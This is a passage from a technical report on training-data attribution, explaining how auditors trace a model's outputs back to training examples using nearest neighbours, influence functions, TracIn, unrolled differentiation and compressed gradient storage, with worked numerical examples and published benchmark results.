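To judge whether a score is high, the program needs a calibration set, a few hundred labelled examples that the network didn't train on. It computes the score of each one for its correct label, and then calculates

p_j(x) = the share of calibration examples with a score of at least α(x, j)

The method predicts the label with the largest p. This p is the prediction's *credibility*, a measure of how well the training data support the prediction.

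As a small example, take a network with three layers that reads handwritten digits, and let k be 5. Someone gives it an ordinary picture of a 6, and then a copy with slight changes intended to make the network see a 5. The neighbours might have these labels:

| Input | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Prediction | Neighbours that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 6 | 6, 6, 5, 6, 8 | 6, 6, 6, 5, 6 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 3 |
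| Altered 6 | 6, 6, 6, 5, 6 | 6, 5, 5, 6, 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 6 |

Suppose 12 of 20 calibration pictures have a score of 3 or more, and only 2 have a score of 6 or more. The credibility is then 0.6 for the ordinary picture and 0.1 for the altered one. In the last layer, each picture's nearest training examples all share one label, so an auditor who looked only at that layer would not notice anything wrong with the altered picture.

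Papernot and McDaniel's method used 75 neighbours per layer and was about as accurate as the network alone, scoring 99.1% against 99.2% on handwritten digits. It was much better at detecting inputs unlike the training data. When they showed the digit network pictures of letters, the network's probability for its chosen digit averaged 33%, while the method's credibility score averaged 6%. In his keynote the same year, Papernot recommended using the neighbours to explain predictions and to reject manipulated inputs.

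Papernot and McDaniel examined a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football, which a popular image model had labelled "basketball". Earlier researchers had taken this as a sign of racial bias. The ten nearest training images with that label showed seven black and three white players, often with a ball in the air. Papernot and McDaniel suspected that the ball had contributed to the mistake, and when they cropped it out, the prediction changed to "racket". The nearest images helped them choose this experiment, but it tested the influence of the ball in the photograph. Nobody retrained the model without the basketball pictures to test their influence.

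Later tests were less favourable. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, designed an attack that moves an input towards training examples of the wrong class at every layer. When they let each pixel change by at most 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 98.83% to 17.44%, compared with 88.91% under the attack that Papernot and McDaniel had tried. Rejecting predictions with credibility below 0.1 still let through 28% of the successful attacks and reduced accuracy on unaltered digits to 91.15%. So if someone had a motive to manipulate an input, agreement among its neighbours is weak evidence that the prediction is sound.

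The neighbours may also fail to explain ordinary mistakes. *Where do Models go Wrong?* (2021) searched for the nearest neighbours of images that a network had misclassified. The neighbours looked similar, but the network had classified most of them correctly.

### Activations against gradients in language models

A language model's output does not come from a short list of labels, so researchers use its activations only to rank training examples by similarity, not to predict the output from the labels of the nearest ones. The main alternative to activations is per-example gradients.

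Comparisons of activation-based and gradient methods have produced contradictory results. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) compared the activations of the model's last layer with influence functions, the best-known family of gradient methods. The activations worked better for finding training examples of the same class as a test example and, on two datasets, for choosing examples for fine-tuning (training an existing model further on a small dataset).

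Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, got the opposite result from a different test. They fine-tuned a model with 500 million weights on many random subsets of the data, then checked how well each attribution method predicted which subsets gave a lower loss on a test example. On a scale where 100 is a perfect ranking, using the last layer's activations scored an average of 3.86 over four datasets. A method that only compares words, giving more weight to rare ones, averaged 9.98, and the best gradient method averaged 18.45.

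The tests measure different things. Similarity search has a natural advantage when the task is to find an example of the same class, because that means finding a similar example. Sun and colleagues measured what happens when the training data change, which is much closer to the question of why a model gave an output. Such differences probably explain many of the conflicts in the literature. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that plain BM25 text search beats gradient methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others. *DATE-LM* (2025) compared methods on several practical tasks and found none that was best at all of them.

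An auditor could save computation by using activations to select training examples and computing gradients only for those, but this filter could discard many of the documents that a gradient method would rank highest. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares 12 attribution methods on seven language models, each fine-tuned on five datasets. One test used one method's scores to predict which of two training documents another method would rank higher, a task where guessing is right half the time. Two gradient methods generally predicted each other's rankings with more than 75% accuracy, but no pairing of an activation method with a gradient method exceeded 65%.

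This disagreement alone does not show that the gradient methods are right. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) finds that the similarity of two gradients in a language model depends mainly on the format of the answers rather than the content of the task. The stronger evidence against raw activations is their poor score in the retraining test.

Similarity can do well in that test if the vectors come from a model trained for the purpose. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on 10,000 different subsets of training data and recorded the results. They then trained a small network to turn each text into a vector so that similarity between vectors would predict those results. This method scored 26.23, better than any gradient method they tried. It stores only 384 numbers per example, which would take less than 1 GB for the example run. But the method relies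 on the 10,000 fine-tuning runs to measure how data affect a model, and it is unclear how well it would carry over to pretraining.

### Why a similar example may not be a cause

For an auditor, a training example is a cause of an output if the model would have answered differently without it. Suppose two training texts begin "The capital of Australia is", and one continues with "Canberra" and the other with "Sydney". A language model's activations at the word "is" depend only on the text up to and including that word, so at any given point in training they are identical for both texts. A search that compares these activations would rank the two texts equally, even though one made "Canberra" more likely and the other made it less likely.

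Activations also don't show how much the model learned from a text. With cross-entropy loss, if the model gives the correct token a probability p, the derivative of the loss with respect to that token's raw score (the number that the model converts into a probability) is

p − 1

When the model is unsure and gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to that answer's logit is −0.5. Once the model has learned the fact and the probability is 0.999, the derivative is −0.001, so the push towards the correct answer is 500 times weaker. A text that entered the run late may therefore resemble the output perfectly but have contributed almost nothing to it. If a thousand pages state the same fact, removing any one of them probably makes no difference, even though together they taught the model the answer.

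A training example can also affect an output without resembling it. Texts that trained the model to answer briefly and confidently may have affected its answer about Australia, even if they don't mention the country. A similarity search is unlikely to find them.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes models that retrieve training examples for their own outputs. It claims only that the model represents the retrieved examples in a similar way to its output, not that they influenced it. This is a sensible standard for an audit report too. To show a cause, an auditor can delete the most similar examples together and replay the training run, though this usually takes almost as much compute as training again. If the output changes, the deleted examples were a cause. If it doesn't, the cause may be something that the search ranked low.

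### Should a developer save activations?

The finished model's activations can be recomputed, so storing them only saves time. Running all the examples through the model again takes roughly a third as much arithmetic as training, because it doesn't compute gradients. Storing the activations makes sense for a developer who expects to search them often.

In the example run, one vector per block for each sequence, averaged over its tokens, takes

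24 blocks × 2,048 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 98 KB

or about 98 GB for the million sequences. This is about as much as eight full checkpoints. The average may hide the one relevant sentence in a sequence of 1,024 tokens, but keeping a vector for every token takes about 100 TB. For comparison, a full checkpoint at every one of the 1,000 steps would take 12 TB, and an auditor could use those to compute the activations of any text at any point in training. Keeping only the averaged vectors of the last block reduces the cost to about 4 GB.

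An auditor who wants activations from earlier in the run needs a checkpoint from that point or an exact replay. The checkpoint only needs to contain the weights, which take up 4 GB in the example run. If the developer has deleted some of the data, the activations for that data are also lost unless someone stored them.

Researchers use earlier checkpoints to track how a model's *features* develop. A feature is a direction in the space of activations that tends to correspond to a recognisable pattern, such as a plural noun or a line of code. Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them.

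*Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) trains a separate autoencoder for every layer at every checkpoint and represents each activation with 32 dictionary entries. It then pairs features from neighbouring checkpoints that respond to the same texts, rejecting pairs whose similarity is below 0.5. The pairs form chains that show when a feature first appears and whether it lasts until the final checkpoint, at step 143,000.

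Another tool, the crosscoder, learns one dictionary of features for several checkpoints at once. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses it to compare how strongly a feature is present at two points in pretraining. If the feature's strength is 0.2 at the earlier checkpoint and 1.8 at the later one, the later checkpoint's share is 1.8 / (0.2 + 1.8) = 0.9, so the feature belongs mostly to the later model. A share near 0.5 means both models have it.

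*Learning to Read Out* (2026) examines the weights that turn the last activation into a score for each possible next token, in a language model with 160 million weights. A dictionary of features fitted to the final checkpoint described that checkpoint well but failed on early ones, while dictionaries fitted to many checkpoints together described both. An auditor with only the final weights would therefore miss structure that existed earlier in training. However, *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) cautions that the features found by a crosscoder, a dictionary fitted jointly in this way, only approximate what a network has learned.

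Knowing when a feature appeared can narrow the search for its causes. If a feature involved in a harmful answer is absent from the example run's checkpoint at step 400 and present at step 500, an auditor can use the execution log to identify the 100,000 sequences that the model trained on in between. Those sequences are a good place to start, but earlier ones may also have contributed, so the rest of the data can't be ruled out. A feature that appears and disappears between two saved checkpoints will be missing from both, but an auditor who can replay those steps exactly can still recover it.

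## How do gradients link a prediction to training examples?

To measure how far a training example caused an output, an auditor can treat the output as a text and compare the model's loss on it with and without the example in training. The effect of a training example z on an output z′ is then

L(z′, w₋) − L(z′, w)

where w stands for the final weights and w₋ for the weights that the same training would have produced without z. A positive number means that the loss rises when z is missing, so z made the output more likely. This is the *leave-one-out* effect, and Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, call it the gold standard for attribution.

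Hardly anyone can measure how deleting each training sequence would change a prediction. Each deletion requires repeating an average of 55% of the example run, so testing all million sequences would take as much compute as 550,000 full runs. Gradient methods try to estimate the same change without retraining.

Retraining a model with new random starting weights and a new data order changes the loss on the output even if no data are missing. A method that allows for this randomness can only estimate what the training procedure does on average. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) therefore fixes the starting weights and the data order, and estimates how this particular model would have turned out with different examples. An auditor investigating a deployed model usually wants to know this, but can check the answer by retraining only if someone kept the execution log.

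### Influence functions

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought a technique from the statistics of the 1970s to machine learning. Instead of removing z outright, they worked out what happens when z counts slightly more or less in training. Suppose training finds the weights w that minimise the average loss over n examples,

R(w) = (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, w)

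Now let z count a little more, by adding ε L(z, w) to this average. The minimum moves from w to w + Δ. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

∇R(w + Δ) + ε ∇L(z, w + Δ) = 0

For a small change, ∇R(w + Δ) is approximately ∇R(w) + HΔ. Here H is the *Hessian*, a table of second derivatives that gives the rate at which each entry of the gradient changes as each weight changes. Since w was the old minimum, ∇R(w) is zero. Dropping products of two small quantities leaves

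HΔ + ε ∇L(z, w) ≈ 0, so Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, w)

Removing z is the same as setting ε to −1/n. Multiplying the resulting change in the weights by the gradient of the output's loss gives the influence function's estimate of the leave-one-out effect:

(1/n) ∇L(z′, w)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, w)

The first factor, the gradient for the output, shows which weights the output's loss depends on. The last factor, the training gradient, is large for examples that the model still gets wrong, so outliers and mislabelled examples tend to have a lot of influence. The inverse Hessian in the middle accounts for how strongly the other examples constrain each weight. Suppose a model has two weights, the loss has a curvature of 10 along the first and 0.1 along the second, and z has a gradient of (1, 1). The inverse Hessian turns this gradient into (0.1, 10), so the second weight moves a hundred times as far as the first because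 the rest of the data constrain it less.

A model with one weight shows how good the approximation is. The loss on a number x is half the squared distance between x and the weight, and the training data are 1, 2 and 6. The best weight is their average, 3. The gradient for the example 6 is 3 − 6 = −3 and the Hessian is 1, so the formula predicts that removing 6 changes the weight by −3/3 = −1, to 2. The weight actually falls to 1.5. The prediction is inaccurate because removing a third of the data is not a small change. With n training examples, the actual change in this model is n/(n − 1) times the predicted change, so the error is negligible for a million examples.

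The Hessian also accounts for influence that similarity search cannot find. Koh and Liang trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left out the Hessian, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise a given 7. When they included it, they found that many of those images had made the correct answer less likely.

Koh and Liang also gave an example that resembles an audit. They removed most of the children from a dataset of diabetic patients, so that three of the four who remained had returned to hospital, and then trained a model to predict which patients would return. The model made wrong predictions for many children. Its weights did not make the cause obvious, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight than the one marking a patient as a child. But when they examined the prediction for one of these children, the four children in the training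 data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

That model was a logistic regression, which has a single minimum that training can reach. Deep networks violate both assumptions behind the derivation. Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, so ∇R(w) is not zero. The loss surface may also be flat or curve downwards in some directions. The inverse Hessian is infinite in a flat direction and has the wrong sign in a downward one. The usual fix is *damping*, which adds a small positive number to the curvature in every direction. Koh and Liang used damping to obtain good estimates for an unconverged network, but that network had only 2,616 weights.

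For the example run, the Hessian would have 10¹⁸ entries and take up 4 million terabytes. Programs avoid building it by computing its product with one vector at a time or by replacing it with an approximation. A common approximation is GᵀG plus damping, where each row of G is the gradient of one training example. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) also uses this approximation.

An influence function can be computed from just the final weights and the training data. However, its derivation treats the final weights as a minimum of the training loss and leaves out the training steps that led to them, so the estimate for an example is the same whether it was used in the first step or the last.

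Berdoz and colleagues use the same two records but avoid computing a gradient for every training example. Starting from the finished model, they take ten small training steps that make the output more likely. They then return to the finished model and take ten steps that make the output less likely. They rank training examples by how much their loss differs between the two altered models, on the hypothesis that the examples most affected by training on the output also influenced it most. When they removed the top-ranked examples and retrained a small model on literary texts, the loss on the output rose more than when they removed examples chosen by three other methods, but they tested only four outputs. Their score is an absolute value, so it doesn't show whether an example made the output more or less likely.

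### Adding up the effects over the run

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduces TracIn, a method that follows how the loss on an example z′ changes during training. Suppose that loss was 5 before training and 2 afterwards. Some steps lowered it and others raised it, and together these changes add up to the drop of 3. TracIn credits each training example with the change in the steps that used it.

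For a small step, the drop in the loss on z′ is approximately

L(z′, wₜ) − L(z′, wₜ₊₁) ≈ −∇L(z′, wₜ) · (wₜ₊₁ − wₜ)

If the step used only z and followed the simplest rule, the weights changed by −η ∇L(z, wₜ), where η is the learning rate. Substituting this gives

η ∇L(z′, wₜ) · ∇L(z, wₜ)

In a batch of b examples, each example has its own term, divided by b. The dot product is positive when the gradients for z and z′ point in broadly the same direction, so a step that reduces the loss on z also reduces the loss on z′.

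Exact use of this formula requires the weights at every step. Pruthi and colleagues considered replaying the run impractical and used saved checkpoints instead. With wᵢ for the weights at checkpoint i and ηᵢ for the learning rate before it, the practical version is

TracIn(z, z′) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇L(z, wᵢ) · ∇L(z′, wᵢ)

Here is the calculation for a model with two weights, two checkpoints and a learning rate of 0.1:

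| Checkpoint | Gradient of z | Gradient of z′ | Dot product | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | 4 | 0.4 |
| Last | (0.5, −1) | (1, 1) | −0.5 | −0.05 |

The sum is 0.35, so the training example appears to have made the output more likely. An auditor with only the last checkpoint would get −0.05 and conclude the opposite. The final weights show what another step on z would do after the model has already learned most of what it could from z.

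Pruthi and colleagues assumed that training uses every example once between one checkpoint and the next, but the example run uses each sequence only once in total, so the sum includes a step on z that never happened. The better estimate is 0.4 if the run used z just before the early checkpoint, and −0.05 if it used z just before the last one. The execution log records when z was used, so an auditor can tell which estimate applies. Pruthi and colleagues saw some advantage in ignoring the order, since another run would shuffle the data differently. That makes sense for judging a dataset, but it discards useful evidence when auditing a single model.

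The scores also depend on which checkpoints are used. Gradients become tiny once the loss has levelled off, so the last checkpoint alone gives noisy scores. In a test on handwritten digits, scores from one checkpoint in the middle of the run agreed better with the step-by-step calculation than scores from the last one did. Pruthi and colleagues recommend saving checkpoints most often where the loss is falling fastest, while avoiding the unstable first steps. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that public checkpoints, often 1,000 steps apart, were too sparse to capture the rapid formation of certain components in language models. The researchers had to retrain four small models from scratch and save checkpoints more often.

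TracIn scores also differ from the leave-one-out effect, which is near zero for each of a thousand pages that state the same fact. TracIn credits each page with the drop in loss when the model trained on it, and the earliest pages usually get the most credit because the model had more left to learn. These scores help an auditor find where a fact came from, but they don't predict the effect of deleting one page.

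### Why Adam's moments belong in the calculation

The TracIn derivation depends on the simplest update rule, whereas most language models train with Adam or its variant AdamW, which also shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Leaving aside that shrinkage and some corrections for the first steps, Adam changes a weight by

−η · m / √v

where m is the running average of its gradients and v the running average of their squares. Dividing by √v gives larger steps to weights whose gradients have been small.

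Dividing by √v can reverse the sign of a score. At the last checkpoint in the table, the two weights contribute 0.5 and −1 to the dot product. Suppose √v is 0.25 for the first weight and 1 for the second. The divided terms are 2 and −1, which sum to 1, so the checkpoint's contribution becomes 0.1 instead of −0.05. An auditor without v could not detect this change, because the weights and gradients are the same in both cases.

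The moments also spread an example's effect over later steps. With a decay rate of 0.9, a tenth of z's gradient enters m in the step that uses z, so most of its effect on the weights comes later. Its effect on v can last much longer. With a common decay rate of 0.999, half of z's contribution to v remains after 693 steps, which is most of the example run. During that time, an unusually large gradient from z reduces how much the weights change in response to other examples.

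Some methods account for part of this. *OptiSelect* (2026) describes LESS as a method that extends TracIn with Adam's second moment to select fine-tuning data, and that selects better data than plain TracIn for models trained with Adam. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library for attribution and replaces z's gradient with the update that Adam would have made from z alone, given the moments just before that step. To compute this update, the auditor needs the moments from the same point in the run as the weights.

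*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a method related to TracIn on models trained with AdamW. The version that included AdamW's moments was more accurate in every setting, and in one language-model setting its rank correlation with retraining was nearly double that of the other version. This casts doubt on Pruthi and colleagues' earlier expectation that the practical form of TracIn would stay the same for other optimizers.

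### Following a change to the end of the run

Even with the right optimizer, TracIn measures only the immediate effect of each step. If the program had skipped training example z at step 100, the weights would have been slightly different, which would have changed the gradients at step 101 and every later step. Methods that *unroll* the training run account for these later changes.

Suppose that leaving out z shifts the weights by δ. Under the simplest rule, the shift after the next step is

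δ − ηHδ = (I − ηH) δ

where H is the Hessian of that step's batch and I the identity matrix. Each later step multiplies the shift by another such factor. For a single weight with a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, the factor is 0.9, and only 0.5% of the shift is left after 50 steps. With a curvature of 0.01, 95% is left. With a curvature of −1, the factor is 1.1 and the shift grows 117-fold. Two examples with the same TracIn score can therefore have very different effects on the finished model.

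Multiplying these factors for all the steps from t + 1 to the end, and ignoring the division by batch size, gives the effect of removing z at step t:

ηₜ ∇L(z′, w_final)ᵀ · (product of the later factors I − ηH) · ∇L(z, wₜ)

Unlike TracIn, unrolled differentiation uses the gradient of the output only at the final weights, since the auditor wants to know how the finished model responds. It also doesn't require training to have reached a minimum, unlike the influence function. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) notes that the calculation can account for the learning-rate schedule and when an example appeared in the run.

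For AdamW, Deng and colleagues track changes in the weights and both moments together. Their program works backwards from the last step and needs each step's batch, learning rate and moments, plus the gradient of every example in the batch. Saving the moments in full for the example run would take 8 TB, and saving the per-example gradients would take 4,000 TB. In practice, the program keeps only a small part of each gradient, which loses some accuracy.

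A developer can capture per-example gradients during the original training run, when the program already does most of the necessary arithmetic. *Traceprop* (2026) points out that computing them afterwards takes one or two extra passes through the data. More importantly, an extra pass with the final weights does not reproduce the gradients the examples had during training.

Replay removes most of the storage. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) treats the entire training run as one function and differentiates through it. Each example has an importance, normally 1, and the program computes how the loss on the output would change if that importance changed. It starts from the final training state and works backward one step at a time, tracking how sensitive the output is to every model weight and optimizer moment. At each step it computes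 a score for every example in the batch, so one pass back through the run scores all million sequences.

This calculation needs the training states in reverse order. To avoid saving all of them, Engstrom and colleagues' algorithm, REPLAY, splits the run into segments and saves the state at the start of each. It then replays the segments from last to first, splitting each again in the same way. With ten segments at each level, the example run would need about 30 saved states at a time, or 360 GB, and about 4,000 training steps instead of 1,000. An auditor who already has a checkpoint every 100 steps could replay each stretch just once, with temporary space for 100 states.

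*MAGIC* uses this algorithm to compute influence without assuming that training reached a minimum. Its estimates of the effect of removing a random 1% of the data matched retraining almost perfectly, including for a language model with 2 billion weights that Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned. Each output requires a separate backward pass through the whole training run, which takes roughly as much compute as training, according to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026). That much compute may be acceptable for investigating one seriously harmful answer, but it is hardly practical for a thousand.

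The method can fail even with good records. Engstrom and colleagues found that for standard training procedures the result is often infinite, because tiny changes early in the run grow enormously by the end. They had to modify the training to make the output respond smoothly, so a developer who wants this kind of audit has to plan for it before the run. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports the same difficulty in a language model with 86 million weights. The calculation over the full run overflowed, and a version that limited the growth did barely better than chance. But the estimates agreed well with retraining over stretches of 100 steps from intermediate checkpoints.

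Unrolling a short stretch of training can still be useful. If a harmful feature appeared between steps 400 and 500 of the example run, unrolling those steps can rank the sequences the program used in between. The ranking would apply to the model at step 500, though, and later training may have strengthened or weakened the feature. SOURCE, the method in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, is a compromise that takes less computation. It divides the run into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as stable within each one, as *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) explains, so it can cover the whole run with a few checkpoints.

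### The records each method needs

All these methods need the training examples themselves. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning, had training logs that contained only hashes of the model's answers. Nobody can compute a gradient from a hash, so the study instead examined new answers generated from a saved checkpoint.

| Method | Weights | Optimizer moments | Learning rates | Data order |
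|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Final | No | No | No |
| Berdoz and colleagues' reverse method | Final | No | No | No |
| TracIn | Several checkpoints | No | Yes | Only to match each example to the right checkpoint |
| TracIn adapted to Adam | Several checkpoints | At the same checkpoints | Yes | Only to match each example to the right checkpoint |
| SOURCE | Several checkpoints | Not in its basic form | Yes | No |
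| Deng and colleagues' AdamW method | Every step, to compute the per-example gradients | Every step | Yes | Yes |
| *MAGIC* | Initial state, then replay | Initial state, then replay | Yes | Yes |

If replay is exact, an auditor can recompute everything in the table from the initial training state, the execution log and the data. Otherwise, the saved checkpoints limit which methods the auditor can use. Saving only the weights at 11 points in the example run takes 44 GB and is enough for TracIn in its original form. Saving the moments too adds 88 GB, but is probably worthwhile for a model trained with Adam, because the auditor can then use the update rule that trained the model and restart the run from any of those points.

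## How far can stored gradients be compressed, and can the results be trusted?

Even at 2 bytes per number instead of 4, the per-example gradients of the example run take up 2 petabytes (PB), while the training text takes up about 4 GB. Hardly anyone will keep 2 PB to audit a small model, so a developer who wants to store gradients has to compress them heavily.

Exact compression doesn't help here. For one sequence, the gradient of a weight matrix is a sum of 1,024 products, one per token. Each product multiplies the activation entering the layer by the gradient of the loss at the layer's output. A program could store these pairs of vectors and multiply them later, but Liu and colleagues show that this saves space only if the number of tokens is below

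(inputs × outputs) / (inputs + outputs)

For a matrix with 2,048 inputs and 2,048 outputs, storing the pairs of vectors saves space only if the sequence is shorter than 1,024 tokens. The sequences in the example run are exactly that long, so the pairs take as much space as the gradient, and any real saving has to lose information.

### Random projection

Most methods shrink gradients by *random projection*. It replaces a long vector g with k numbers, each of which adds up all the entries of g with random signs:

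aⱼ = (1/√k) Σᵢ sⱼᵢ gᵢ

Each sign sⱼᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the program uses the same signs for every gradient. Suppose a second gradient h shrinks to b in the same way. The product aⱼbⱼ contains terms such as g₁h₁, where the same sign appears twice and multiplies to +1. It also contains cross terms such as g₁h₂, which are as likely to be added as subtracted and so average to zero. On average, therefore, the dot product of a and b equals the dot product of g and h.

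Any one set of signs leaves some error in the similarity, typically about 1/√k for two unrelated gradients of length 1, or 0.03 when k is 1,024. If the program projects the example run's 168 weight matrices separately and they all contribute equally, the error in the overall similarity falls to about 0.0024. Even then, if an auditor ranks a million unrelated sequences, about 17 would appear to have a similarity above 0.01 by chance.

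Projection can also require a very large number of signs. Projecting the gradient of a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix to 1,024 numbers takes 4.3 billion of them, more than the model has weights. TRAK, a method from 2023, projected whole gradients this way. Li and colleagues describe two methods from 2024, LoGRA and TrackStar, that instead multiply the gradient by a small random matrix on each side. This turns a 2,048 × 2,048 gradient into a 32 × 32 table and needs only 131,072 random numbers, though the errors can be larger. The program can also shrink the activations and output gradients before multiplying them, so it never has to build the full gradient.

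With 1,024 numbers per matrix at 4 bytes each, the example run's million sequences take 688 GB, about as much as 57 full checkpoints.

### Replacing a table with two lists

LoRIF, which Li and colleagues presented in January 2026, compresses the projected gradients further. It approximates each 32 × 32 table with two lists of 32 numbers, u and v. The entry in row i and column j is uᵢ times vⱼ. For example, the lists (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 1) produce this table:

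| | 2 | 4 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| **2** | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| **3** | 6 | 12 | 3 |

A table that two lists can produce has *rank one*. Storing the lists takes 64 numbers per matrix instead of 1,024, which brings the example run's gradients down to 43 GB. A developer can get a closer approximation by adding up several such tables, but each additional table requires storing two more lists.

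The gradient from one token has rank one, but a sequence's gradient is the sum of 1,024 of these, so two lists usually capture only part of it. Li and colleagues found that the two lists kept 30% to 38% of the projected gradients' squared size for GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million weights. The share was about the same for a model with 7 billion weights and 55% to 74% for one with 70 billion, though they don't attribute the difference to size alone.

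LoRIF makes up for much of this loss by starting from a larger projection. A 128 × 128 table has 16 times as many entries as a 32 × 32 one, but its two lists are only four times as long. In the example run, the larger tables would take 11 TB and their lists 172 GB. Li and colleagues found that using storage for a larger projection improved accuracy more than using it for extra lists.

Larger projections also make the Hessian take more memory to store. Its usual approximation has a row and a column for every projected number, so 128 × 128 tables would require 180 GB for the example run's 168 matrices. LoRIF keeps only the directions in which the training gradients are strongest. In a direction with strength σ, the influence function divides the gradient by σ² + λ, where λ is the damping. LoRIF divides by λ alone in the directions it drops. If σ² = 99 and λ = 1, dropping a direction means dividing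 by 1 instead of 100. The error is smaller when σ is smaller, so the weakest directions are the safest to drop.

### Testing the scores by retraining

To test whether compressed gradients still identify influential data, Li and colleagues used the same kind of retraining test as Sun and colleagues. They drew 100 random halves of the 232,585 sequences used to train GPT-2 small, trained five new models on each half and averaged the results to reduce the effect of chance. For each of 487 test texts, they added up the attribution scores of the sequences in each half and checked whether halves with higher totals gave a lower loss on that text. The result is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the scores rank the halves correctly and near 0 if they are useless. The same test on the example run would take as much compute as 250 full runs.

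The table below gives storage in GiB, a unit about 7% larger than a GB.

| Method | Correlation | Storage | Time for 487 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, which recomputes the training gradients | 0.39 | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours |
| LoRIF with 32 pairs of lists | 0.34 | 511 GiB | 287 s |
| LoGRA, large projection | 0.31 | 575 GiB | 211 s |
| LoGRA, smaller projection | 0.21 | 144 GiB | 56 s |
| LoRIF with one pair of lists | 0.21 | 17 GiB | 26 s |
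| Dot product without the Hessian | 0.06 | 575 GiB | 210 s |

With one pair of lists, LoRIF was about as accurate as LoGRA, which used nearly nine times as much storage. But a correlation of 0.21 is weak, partly because of the compression. When Li and colleagues kept the full tables at the same projection size, the correlation rose to 0.35, but the tables took up 2,298 GiB. Leaving out the Hessian reduced accuracy even more than heavy compression did.

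LoRIF saves time mainly because reading the gradients from disk takes longer than comparing them. In a separate timing test with 1,000 queries, LoGRA took 211 seconds, 96% of it loading gradients. Storing lists instead of tables reduced this to 11 seconds, and simplifying the Hessian reduced it to 7.

The largest test used Apertus-70B, an open model with 70 billion weights, and its 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, which Li and colleagues shortened to 512 tokens each. Computing and compressing the gradients took 186 to 200 hours on two H200 GPUs. Scoring 1,000 of the model's answers against all the examples then took 222 seconds with 334 GiB of storage, or 844 seconds with a larger projection and 1,335 GiB. LoGRA took 1,088 seconds and used 1,815 GiB.

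Retraining a model of this size hundreds of times would take too much compute, so Li and colleagues used a less demanding test called tail-patch. They trained the finished model for one more step on the 48 top-ranked examples and measured how much the probability of its answer rose. The increase was 0.26% with LoRIF's smaller projection and 0.39% with the larger one, compared with 0.18% for LoGRA.

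This is much weaker evidence than retraining. It shows that the examples would push the finished model towards its answer, but not that they did so during training. It also favours gradient methods, which look for examples with this effect. On GPT-2 small, gradient methods that did well in one test also did well in the other, which is somewhat reassuring. However, no such check exists for the 70-billion-weight model, and neither large model was tested on its pretraining data.

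### Store, recompute or score during training

Storing compressed gradients lets auditors answer later questions quickly, but limits which questions they can ask. Auditors can recompute the finished model's gradients, but gradients from during training are lost unless the developer saves them or an auditor can recover the model's weights from that point in training.

An auditor can't undo the compression later. For example, Adam divides each entry of the gradient by its own √v, but a random projection mixes the entries together. Liu and colleagues point out that this division therefore has to come before the projection. Their software library, dattri-LLM, can instead keep a random selection of unmixed entries. Adding up the gradients of all the tokens also prevents the auditor from telling which sentence in a training text mattered.

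Stored gradients remain usable after the developer has deleted the training data. dattri-LLM files each gradient under a hash of the text, so an auditor with a copy of a suspect document can look up its gradient. Keeping gradients is also a privacy risk, since they can reveal the text they came from.

Recomputing the gradients for each query takes almost no storage and lets an auditor investigate nearly any question later, including those that depend on methods nobody has invented yet. But it requires the training data and the weights from the point in training that the auditor wants to examine. It is also slow. EK-FAC, for example, took 20 hours. Berdoz and colleagues' reverse method needs no training gradients, but its passes over the data for a single output of the example run would take about two thirds as much arithmetic as training.

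A third option, used by In-Run Data Shapley (2025), is to compute the scores during training and keep only the scores. The method adapts the *Shapley value* from game theory, which is the average improvement a training example brings when added to different subsets of the other examples. Computing this directly would require training on a huge number of subsets.

For one small training step, the change in the loss on a target text is, to a first approximation, the sum of the TracIn terms of the examples in the batch. An example's term doesn't depend on which other examples are present, so the program can skip averaging over subsets, which makes the calculation much easier. The program adds up these terms over the run and discards the gradients.

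For 100 target texts, the example run's scores would take only 400 MB. But someone has to choose the targets before training starts, which rules out most investigations because they begin with an output that nobody expected. The method suits questions that a developer can foresee, such as which sequences make the model more likely to give instructions for building a weapon. An auditor who can replay the whole run exactly could choose new targets later, but this would require another training run.

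Scoring also slows training. Liu and colleagues used similar scores to discard half of each batch while fine-tuning a model with 1 billion weights. Each step took 146 milliseconds instead of 89. Their batches had only eight examples, so computing the target's gradient probably took up a larger share of each step than it would in the example run.

### Removing one sequence at a time

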